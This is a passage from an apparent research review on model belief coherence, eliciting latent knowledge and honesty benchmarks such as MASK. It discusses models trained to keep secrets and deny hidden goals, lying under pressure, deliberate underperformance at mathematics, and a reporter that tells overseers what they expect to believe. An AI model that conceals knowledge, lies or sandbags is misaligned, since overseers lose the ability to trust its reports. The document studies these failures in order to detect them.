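Suppose a model focuses on a patient's age in one conversation and arrives at a probability of 30%, but focuses on their normal blood pressure in another and arrives at 12%. If the threshold for screening is 20%, the model should recommend it only in the first conversation. A researcher who took the probability from one conversation and the decision from the other would find a contradiction, even though the model had acted on its estimate both times. This could explain some of the mismatches in the betting and sufficiency tests, which collected probabilities and actions separately. It can't explain the contradictions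 that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found within a single reply.

### Games and grid worlds

Decisions are harder to interpret when the model has to work out the situation as it acts. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated games against an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The prompt gave the payoffs and the earlier rounds, and the model had to reply with just the letter of its action. The researchers trained probes to read the opponent's strategy from the model's activations. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the strategy the probe found would have earned more than the model's own play. The models also earned less than they would have with the best reply to the strategy they said the opponent was using when asked.

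Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. An observer who explained every choice by the model's beliefs about the opponent and preferences about the payoffs would get both wrong, because this bias is neither. Stronger models did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed when there were two actions, but reappeared when there were three.

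Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that moves through a grid. The model, gpt-oss-20b, saw a text map of a nine-by-nine grid and had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred how much it valued each state from the moves it chose. Their measure of inconsistency is:

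belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Both expected values use the probabilities from the probes. Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is on one square and 40% that it is on another. Moving up is worth 5 from the first square and 0 from the second, and moving right is worth 1 from the first and 4 from the second. The expected values are 3.0 for up and 2.2 for right, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.8.

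The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes' top prediction of the agent's position was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and only 60.8% afterward. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a more precise picture of the grid.

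The fall in the gap is hard to interpret because a less certain belief can shrink it automatically. In the example, if the probes gave each square 50%, both moves would be worth 2.5 and the gap would be zero, even though the agent still moved right. The estimated preferences also predicted moves poorly. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from errors about what the model valued, so this method can confuse belief with preference, as interpreting a single choice can.

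Direct questions avoid some of these problems. In three selected failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way. Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and compared this with its answers to six simple questions about its surroundings. The favoured move changed 682 times, but any of the answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model also switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers were correct in 66 of those cases. Because the researchers asked these questions separately, the model may have had the information without using it to choose a move. On the fragmentation view, reporting whether there is a wall and choosing a move are different elicitation conditions.

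The model's written reasoning affected its choice much more directly. When the researchers added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 95% or more. Pushing its activations toward a particular move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push. An agent's move can therefore depend heavily on the last statement in its reasoning, even when its view of the grid stays the same.

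### How far the coherence extends

The best evidence of coherent belief comes from strong models that reason before answering a yes–no question, with all the evidence in the prompt. The worst failures come mostly from small or older models, often when they had to answer immediately. Since these studies differ in models and tasks, they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a strong model working on a long task. GPT-5.4 mini's trouble with a third action is a reason not to assume that the improvement would carry over. But the model had to choose without the written reasoning that helped models elsewhere, so this result isn't strong evidence that coherence is limited to yes–no decisions.

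Many of the decisions are also almost direct questions. Telling a model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% is practically asking for the probability. Success on such prompts shows that a model gives compatible answers to different versions of one question, but not that it uses the belief in its work when nobody mentions it. The tests of implanted facts, where a model had to write a program or estimate a budget, are better evidence of such use, though they don't measure degrees of belief.

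If someone offered the cake model a bet that most cake recipes call for 450°F, it would probably accept, since the bet repeats a question it has already answered that way. Asking it to choose an oven for a cake shop, where the cheaper option reaches only 400°F, would be more informative. A model that believed 450°F should reject the cheaper oven unless the saving was large enough to make up for badly baked cakes. If it chose the cheaper oven for a trivial saving and gave no sign that the limit mattered, its choice would fit the 350°F in its program, even if it had just bet on 450°F.

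## What inconsistency means for eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even when people can't check its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems safe.

### The guarded diamond

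"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Many of these actions are too complicated for a person to follow. The search might choose a plan that lets a robber put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and walk off with the real one. The predicted footage looks fine. But to predict it correctly, the predictor had to account for the camera filming a screen, so it seems to contain information that the footage doesn't show.

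The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can grade its answers reliably only in simple cases, so developers would train it on those and hope it stays accurate in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

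| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen that nobody notices | No | Yes |

Developers can label only the first two cases correctly. The reporters agree on both, so they fit the training data equally well. If labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

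### One fact about what the model knows

Christiano and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and the person uses a different one. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator would compute the person's variable from the predictor's. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for solutions, states the underlying assumption that both networks reflect the same reality and that there is some way to map one onto the other.

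A single Bayes net gives the same probability that the diamond is in the room, whatever task that probability is used for. The models in the experiments on two-hop questions and implanted facts don't work like that. Christiano and colleagues expected real models to be messy, and perhaps to use different methods of reasoning in different situations. They start with the simple case of a single Bayes net because a method that fails there can't be a general solution. That is a good reason to reject a method that fails, but it doesn't settle what a successful method should report when parts of a model give conflicting answers.

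"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" lists signs of knowledge instead of defining it formally. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, improve the model's performance on its training task, and be helping on the particular input in question. Because these signs depend on what the model is doing at the time, a model could know about the theft while predicting footage but not while doing something else.

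It can be unclear what a model knows even when the facts about the world are clear. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the inverse cube law of gravity, which is plainly false, and the model used the law in one task and rejected it in another. Christiano and colleagues had thought that researchers would start arguing over whether a model "really knew" something only after making significant progress, because the methods they considered failed in cases where the answer seemed obvious.

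### Reporting fragmented knowledge

Suppose the SmartVault's model also writes a nightly security report. It uses the information that the robber took the diamond when it predicts the footage, but treats the diamond as present when it writes the report. A plain "yes" or "no" about whether the diamond is there would be misleading about one of these tasks, so an elicitation method should name the task along with the answer, much as Elga and Rayo's access tables do. The footage task matters most for choosing a plan, because the system selects plans by their predicted footage. Someone deciding whether to trust the security report needs the answer for the report-writing task.

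A model can also contain information that doesn't affect its outputs. A probe might detect the theft in the predictor's activations even if changing that signal affects neither the footage nor the report. By ARC's signs, the model doesn't know about the theft, and its statement that the diamond is safe isn't a lie. The owner would still want to be told, so the method should pass the signal on like a reading from another sensor, without attributing it to the model as a belief. Such a signal can be useful without being very accurate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that an elicitation method can help even when it is no more accurate than other sources, provided it makes different errors.

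The hardest case is a contradiction between two representations that both affect the same task. It would be better to report both, along with what each one influences, than to average them into a 50% chance that the diamond is there. An average would suggest that the model is undecided, when it has two conflicting views. If the owner can have only one answer, it should depend on which mistake would be worse. Losing the diamond is worse than sending a guard to check unnecessarily, so the method could raise an alarm whenever anything that the plan depends on represents the diamond as gone. This rule manages risk but doesn't settle what the model believes. It would also need a limit, since a model with many small inconsistencies could set off alarms constantly.

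### Quirky models

To test elicitation, researchers need models whose hidden answers they know. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 21 + 34 = 65 true and 21 + 34 = 55 false. They trained each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

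A probe trained only on Alice's prompts faces the same ambiguity as ARC's reporter. It could learn to detect the correct answer or the answer that the model is about to give, because the two match in those prompts. Bob's prompts separate them. Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap in AUROC that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to follow Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The most demanding test applied probes trained on Alice's easiest questions to Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap. When difficulty didn't change between training and testing, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

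The results depended on the layer probed, the training questions and the prompts. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, but those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. For one model, Mistral 7B, average recovery across methods fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts came in many styles instead of one.

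Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that learned what the probes' readings normally looked like on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual ones without identifying the right answer. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It was less accurate on subjects where the two characters' answers hardly differed, so it was probably detecting more than Bob's name. Such a warning could be useful for an inconsistent model because it doesn't require deciding which of the model's answers is its belief.

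However, it isn't clear that a quirky model misreports anything. Several of the question sets are about what the character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. If Bob is a character who gets this wrong, a model that gives his wrong answer has answered correctly. The probes show that a model can encode the right answer while giving a different one, but not that it believes the right answer and is hiding it. Each question also has a single correct answer, so the design can't test what a method does when a model has no settled view.

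### Models trained to keep a secret

Secret-keeping models come closer to concealment. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use information and deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word (such as "gold") but never says it. Another follows an extra instruction that arrives in code. The last gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers confirmed that the models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models given the same information in the prompt.

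A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective methods used only text. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message. With these methods, the auditor correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. It did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Adding a request for the word in another language helped.

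Tools that read the activations also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so the secret was present in the activations for only some of the replies. The model has the secret word available when it gives hints but may not represent it at all when it refuses. A reading taken during a refusal could correctly show no trace of the word, and a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that the model had no secret.

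Later work has tried to improve how activations are read. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what the secret word is. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes in words how training changed a model's activations. For most of the secret words, the descriptions mentioned the word much more often for the model that held it than for models with other secrets, so the method wasn't just producing likely guesses. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, which is another reason not to conclude that a concept is absent because a reading doesn't mention it.

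### Whether trained secrets resemble natural ones

Cywiński and colleagues gave each model its secret in a single round of training. They warn that secrets that arise more gradually may be spread more widely through a model and harder to find. Small choices in training can also make a test too easy. In an earlier draft, they hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into some of the training data, which biased the activations so strongly toward the secret word that reading them worked unrealistically well.

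*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a more realistic case. Chinese developers train models such as Qwen3 to censor politically sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse questions about these topics or answer falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers chose 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts they had extracted from an uncensored model's answers.

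The methods that most reliably produced more truthful answers were giving the model plain text to continue instead of a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. No method removed all the falsehoods. In one plain-text prompt, the model had to write the reply of an "Unbiased AI". It gave many more true facts, and often included falsehoods as examples of what a censored model would say. This is good evidence that the model can tell true statements from false ones, but weaker evidence about which kind it relies on when it isn't playing an unbiased or censored AI.

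The researchers also had to score inconsistent answers. When they pooled ten replies to a question, they counted a fact as mentioned if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it, and as a lie if the model contradicted it more often. A model that states a fact four times and contradicts it five times therefore counts as lying about it. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a model that is unsure could also produce that result.

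Censored models are more natural than quirky ones, but someone still trained them to suppress particular answers. Most inconsistencies in ordinary models have other causes. GPT-4 couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because it had probably learned the fact only from son to mother, and starting its reply with "Her son is" wouldn't supply the link from mother to son. Recovery rates for trained-in secrets show how well a method extracts information that the model can use but was trained to withhold. They are a poor guide to how well the method would work when the model has never connected the information to the question.

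### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize ARC's worry about the two reporters as a theorem. They represent an agent's view of the world as a causal model, which specifies how variables such as the diamond's location affect one another. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes.

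The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.
- Its best guess is always right during training.
- In at least one situation outside training, its best guess would be wrong.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that all perform perfectly in training, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Training may then produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of an honest agent.

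The proof compares two goals. One gives a point for the true answer, and the other gives a point for matching the evaluator. During training the evaluator is always right, so both goals reward the same answers. An agent that matches the evaluator in every possible situation therefore gives only true answers in training, and the training method may produce it. When the robber uses the hidden screen, the evaluator believes the diamond is safe, so this agent answers "safe" and earns a point only under the second goal.

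A companion theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them. Every agent that performs perfectly in training then reports the evaluator's view, because an honest answer would lose points wherever the evaluator is wrong. The theorem needs further technical conditions, such as that the agent's answer affects only its own reward.

Both results assume that the agent has one causal model, that this model has the same variables as the real environment, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. They therefore assume that there is a single fact about what the agent believes. If a model has two conflicting representations of the diamond, the definition doesn't determine which answer is honest. The problem that the theorem describes remains even when beliefs are fragmented, because a reporter that simulates the evaluator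 uses neither representation.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training *may* produce the simulator and gives no probability, so honest agents could still be the usual outcome. Real training methods also tend to favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, and nobody has shown that this makes the simulator more likely. Developers could also judge an agent by more than its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from tools that read a model's internals.

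*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model learns from flawed feedback. During training, each prompt describes how easily the evaluator will accept a wrong answer. When the model is used, the prompt describes an evaluator that never accepts one. On one-digit sums where a user proposed an answer, this cut the average rate at which a small model endorsed wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6%. Results varied across nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six learned to follow the description, and three stayed about as agreeable as before. Even the models from the successful runs might have learned to predict a strict evaluator's judgments, in which case they would still be wrong about the hidden screen if the evaluator couldn't detect it.

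### Evidence that could separate the two reporters

We can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator by collecting more correct answers on cases that people understand, because both answer those cases correctly. Checking whether answers agree across rewordings or related questions can't distinguish them either, because the person being simulated would also have a consistent view of the footage.

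Preferring the simpler or faster reporter doesn't reliably help either. This preference favors translation only if translating is easier than simulating a whole person, and Christiano and colleagues point out that translation gets harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor is large and strange enough, simulating a person could be easier.

Comparing answers about two situations with identical footage is more promising. If the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, a human simulator has to give the same answer to both, while a direct translator gives different ones. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. *ELK prize results*, ARC's review of 197 proposals, gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Its answers would vary without tracking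 the diamond, so different answers are good evidence of direct translation only if someone knows which situation is which.

Developers could have someone secretly stage a theft and tamper with the camera, then use that person's account to grade the reporter's answers. This would expose a reporter that simulates someone watching the footage, but not one that simulates a better-informed person who checks for every trick that people know about. That reporter would fail only on tricks that no person could have thought of, and nobody can stage those.

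A reporter may be more likely to translate directly if it reads from an early stage of the predictor's computation. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, whereas a direct translator can use earlier results. Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle layers were more reliable than later ones fits this idea. But reading from an early stage doesn't guarantee a direct translation. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the tampering is complete, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, even if it hasn't yet worked out whether the robber takes it.

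Changing the predictor's state is a stronger test. One prize-winning proposal is to make the smallest change to that state that switches the reporter's answer from "gone" to "there", then rerun the rest of the predictor's computation. If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should affect whatever depends on the diamond, such as what the camera will show if the screen later falls down. If it is a human simulator, the smallest change may be to the predicted footage, which would leave the predictor's representation of the diamond unchanged. *MechELK* (2026) also uses interventions to separate latent knowledge from correlations, and it identified such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. Calculating this figure requires knowing the right answers, so it can't show how well the method would work on questions that people can't check.

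Interventions can also reveal that a model's knowledge is fragmented. If changing one representation alters the predicted footage but not the security report, the report must depend on something else. A researcher who tested only the footage would find a direct translator for that task and could easily mistake it for one that reports everything the model knows.

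## How honesty evaluations decide what a model believes

In the SmartVault example, nobody could check whether the diamond was still there. Honesty evaluations, which test whether a model says what it believes, mostly use facts that people can look up. Looking up a fact shows whether a statement is true, but not whether it is a lie, because that depends on what the speaker believes.

Suppose a man thinks a meeting is on Tuesday but tells a rival it is on Wednesday, to keep her away. He has lied, even if the organisers have moved the meeting to Wednesday without telling him. If he had misread his calendar and thought the meeting was on Wednesday, he would have been honest in saying so. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that the same holds for models, so a model's statement can count as a "knowing falsehood" and still be true.

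*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made to get someone to accept it as true. It criticises developers who treat tests such as TruthfulQA as measures of honesty. Those tests compare answers with the facts, so a model can score higher by learning more, even if it is just as willing to lie.

### How MASK tests for a lie

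MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, has 1,500 examples. For most of them, the test works like this:

1. **Pressure prompt.** The model gets a reason to say something false. In one example, it is a communications officer who must protect a client's reputation "by any means necessary". Someone asks whether the client committed voter fraud and demands a yes or no.
2. **Neutral elicitation.** In separate conversations, the model's only instruction is to be a helpful assistant. It answers the same factual question three times.
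3. **Mapping to a proposition.** A second model, the judge, reads each reply and decides which version of a fixed statement it supports, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was/was not above 5%". A reply like "some people say" supports neither.
4. **Consistency checks.** If the three neutral answers disagree, MASK records no belief. For yes-or-no statements, the model also answers two related questions, and a contradiction there has the same effect.
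5. **Scoring.** A program compares the statement made under pressure with the recorded belief. If they differ, the statement counts as a lie. If they match, it counts as honest. Evasive replies and cases with no recorded belief count as neither.

The headline honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples that count as lies.

This procedure counts the model's neutral answer as its belief if related answers agree. But the related questions aren't always neutral. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, includes the full voter fraud example. One of the related questions is whether it isn't clear that the accusations are "just political attacks". Models often change correct answers under social pressure, so the test could fail to record a belief for an agreeable model here.

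For about 27% of its examples, MASK skips the neutral questions because the prompt states the relevant fact, and it assumes the model believes that fact. Ren and colleagues chose situations where a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking whether the model intended to mislead. They tried to exclude obvious fiction and phrases like "new evidence suggests" that might change what the model believes.

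### What the scores show

These are some of the results that Ren and colleagues first reported in 2025, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

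Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest more often than any other model, but Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that was honest in fewer than one case in seven, got the best honesty score. Llama rarely contradicted its beliefs because it rarely gave a clear answer under pressure or had a consistent belief to contradict.

The same effect complicates the paper's best-known finding, that models trained with more computation were more accurate but lied more. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies. The link between computation and lying weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded cases with no belief, and it disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten answers was one.

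Scores have since risen a lot. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, was 96.3% in October 2026, barely above the 96.1% that led Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025. The test therefore no longer separates the best models well. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

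*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) previews results for seven newer models. Most still fit the old trend, in which more computation goes with less honesty, but two were far more honest than the trend predicts.

A score of 96% includes cases where the model evaded the question or had no belief to contradict. Scale Labs puts the share of such cases at roughly 25% to 35% across models. If that holds for the leading model, it was explicitly honest in only about two-thirds of cases. Evasion can be harmless, but it can also mislead by omission, and MASK doesn't measure that.

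### When the test misreads a belief

A small error rate in identifying a model's beliefs can produce many false accusations of lying. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no statements, 20 of them lies. An honesty test reads every statement correctly but misidentifies the belief behind it in 10% of cases, whether or not the model is lying. Because there are only two possible answers, a misread belief is the opposite of the real one.

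Of the 80 honest statements, 8 now seem to contradict the model's belief, so the test counts them as lies. Of the 20 lies, 2 seem to match the model's belief, so the test misses them. The test therefore flags 18 + 8 = 26 statements as lies, but 8 of them, or 31%, are honest. The honesty score is 74% instead of 80%. These errors are tolerable for comparing models, but much less so for acting on a single flagged statement. The proportion of flagged statements that are honest also grows as lies become rarer. If only 10 of the 100 statements were lies, the test would flag 18, and half of those would be honest.

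With this error rate, no model could score above 90%, because the test would wrongly mark 10% of even a perfectly honest model's answers as lies. The best MASK scores therefore suggest that the test gets fewer beliefs wrong than this, or that its errors aren't independent. The second possibility is worse, because a model trained to give the same false answer everywhere would cause such errors, since its neutral answers would match its lies.

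Ren and colleagues compared MASK's verdicts with their own reading of 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. This checks whether the judge understood the replies, but not whether the model believed what it said in reply to a neutral prompt, because the people and the judge relied on the same replies.

Consistency checks should remove some of the misread beliefs. Suppose they set aside 20 of the 100 statements, including half of those with a misread belief:

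| | All cases kept | Inconsistent cases set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Lies correctly reported | 18 | 15 |
| False accusations | 8 | 4 |
| Lies missed | 2 | 1 |
| Honest statements correctly recognised | 72 | 60 |
| Set aside | 0 | 20 |

The test now labels 19 statements as lies, and only 21% of those labels are wrong. The score depends on how the 20 cases are counted. If they stay in the total and count as "not a lie", as in MASK, the score is 1 − 19/100, or 81%. If they are left out of the total, it is 1 − 19/80, or about 76%. The model is the same either way, and 80% of its statements are still honest.

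In this example, the model lies equally often in the cases that the checks remove and the cases that they keep. A real model might lie more often about subjects it knows little about, where its neutral answers also vary. Dropping those cases would then make it look more honest than it is.

A reader of *The MASK Benchmark*, the post that announced the test, suggested counting only clear lies and clearly honest statements. On the 2025 figures, this gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 64% and Llama 3.2 1B 51%, which reverses their order. MASK's creators replied that this would compare models on different sets of examples, since each model would lose different ones. Publishing the honest, lying and remaining shares separately would avoid this drawback. *Smarter Models Lie Less* criticises the leaderboard for giving only the combined score, because a model could improve that score by becoming more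 evasive or less consistent.

### Three grounds for attributing a belief

To decide what a model believes, MASK uses neutral questions for most examples and the prompt for the rest. These correspond to two of the three signs of belief that Hollinsworth and colleagues accept, neutral elicitation and contextual evidence. The third is training that the model could have done well on only by learning the claim.

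Contextual evidence, such as the output of a tool the model has just called, is the easiest kind to use because anyone can label the transcript without studying the model. But evaluators who rely on it assume that the model noticed and accepted the evidence. In the tests of corrected facts, models sometimes overlooked a correction in a long prompt. A statement that contradicts overlooked evidence is an honest mistake.

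For neutral elicitation, Hollinsworth and colleagues start from a conversation containing some pressure that should lead the model, given its training, to deny a claim. They count the model as believing the claim if it very probably affirms the claim after the smallest change that removes the pressure and leaves no competing incentive. MASK is looser because it replaces the whole scenario. The communications officer becomes a helpful assistant, and the question may also be worded differently. If the answer changes, the pressure is the most likely cause, but the new role or wording might also have contributed.

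Removing a pressure can also remove information. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts, then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer. They treat the first answer as the belief and the switch as deceptive. But the hint came as an answer key, and a sensible person might change their mind after seeing one. They also asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. A "yes" would be false even if the key had persuaded the model.

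Of the three grounds for saying what a model believes, only its training can expose a lie it tells in every conversation. This ground is also the hardest to establish, because a model can predict text about a fact without being able to use the fact in reverse or at the second step of a question, as experiments on the reversal curse and two-hop questions showed.

### The same denial from two models

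When two models deny the same hidden goal, readers can't tell from the transcripts which one is lying, so Hollinsworth and colleagues relied on how each model was trained. Both are versions of Qwen3.6 27B trained to pursue a hidden goal, such as inventing citations on AI safety questions, and to deny having it. The honest model is the one whose own goal differs from the goal both models deny.

With the written reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same form, but a probe distinguished the models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed cut-off, it detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probe was a small neural network that combined activations from several layers and tokens. It was trained mainly on statements that contradicted something earlier in a conversation, not on these hidden goals, so it probably wasn't just detecting the subject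 of each model's training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each of eight models about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. A method that didn't read activations did about as well overall. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and took the difference between the scores for admitting and denying a lie, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

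The labels were cleaner than they would be in practice. The researchers kept a lie only if a monitor reading the model's written reasoning also flagged it, and an honest denial only if the monitor did not flag it. This filtering reduced the influence of models whose training and reasoning pointed to different beliefs.

Two of the eight models show why training can't settle every case. One steered users toward a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified them as business customers. The probe caught 94% of its denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona serving free users might "believe" it has no hidden goal. If each persona has its own beliefs, only the denials to business customers are lies, but if the belief belongs to the weights the personas share, the denials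 to free users are lies too.

The other was a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that, without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal. They checked this explanation with other tools, and it may be right. But if researchers can explain every failure of a lie detector by saying that the belief was missing, no test could show that the detector is unreliable. Researchers need to decide what would count as a missing belief before they see the detector's results.

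### Objections to labelling deception

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and doubt that researchers have examples they can confidently label as such. Behaviour can mislead people without any such attempt. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner will think, whereas a poker player who bluffs has a view of what the opponent will think. One way to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart is to see whether the behaviour changes when the audience is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

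Role-play is a particular problem for MASK. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a possible breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply by describing its own "ramrod straight" posture, then assured the president that every document was secure. MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was writing fiction, which would make its false assurance like an actor's line on stage rather than a lie.

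They also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use. Most of the models judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the prompt author's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher. The questions may have made the models more likely to judge the prompts artificial, so the results don't show what the models were representing while they played the role.

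A deeper problem is that a model's beliefs can shift between contexts. Researchers can often find out what a model believes in a conversation by questioning it further there. But if they suspect it is lying, they can't trust those answers, so they have to ask in another conversation and assume the belief is the same in both. That assumption can fail, as with the prompt that seemed to convince Gemini it was Qwen. A neutral conversation would show that the model believes it is Gemini, and the evaluation would then count its sincere claim to be Qwen as a lie.

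Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to detect intent. They say this avoids many of these problems but not all. Smith and colleagues describe an early version of another test in which the user said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. If Gemma knew the letter was wrong, it knowingly stated a falsehood, but it hardly intended to deceive the user, since it explained what it was doing.

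Smith and colleagues reply that falsehood depends on belief just as deception does. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know its answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Role-play also remains a problem, since it isn't clear whether a fictional character's lines are false statements.

Another reply is to label an answer a lie only when the model's chain of thought includes a plan to lie. Smith and colleagues agree that such labels are usually clear. But this method counts a lie as honest whenever the model leaves its plan unwritten, so it can't show whether a detector would work on a model that doesn't write its plans down.

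As a third kind of support, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered under pressure and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had labeled as clearly honest or a lie. This is good evidence that many of the statements contradicted what the model would say outside the role, but weaker evidence that it was lying, because a model that was only playing a part would also say afterward that its lines were false.

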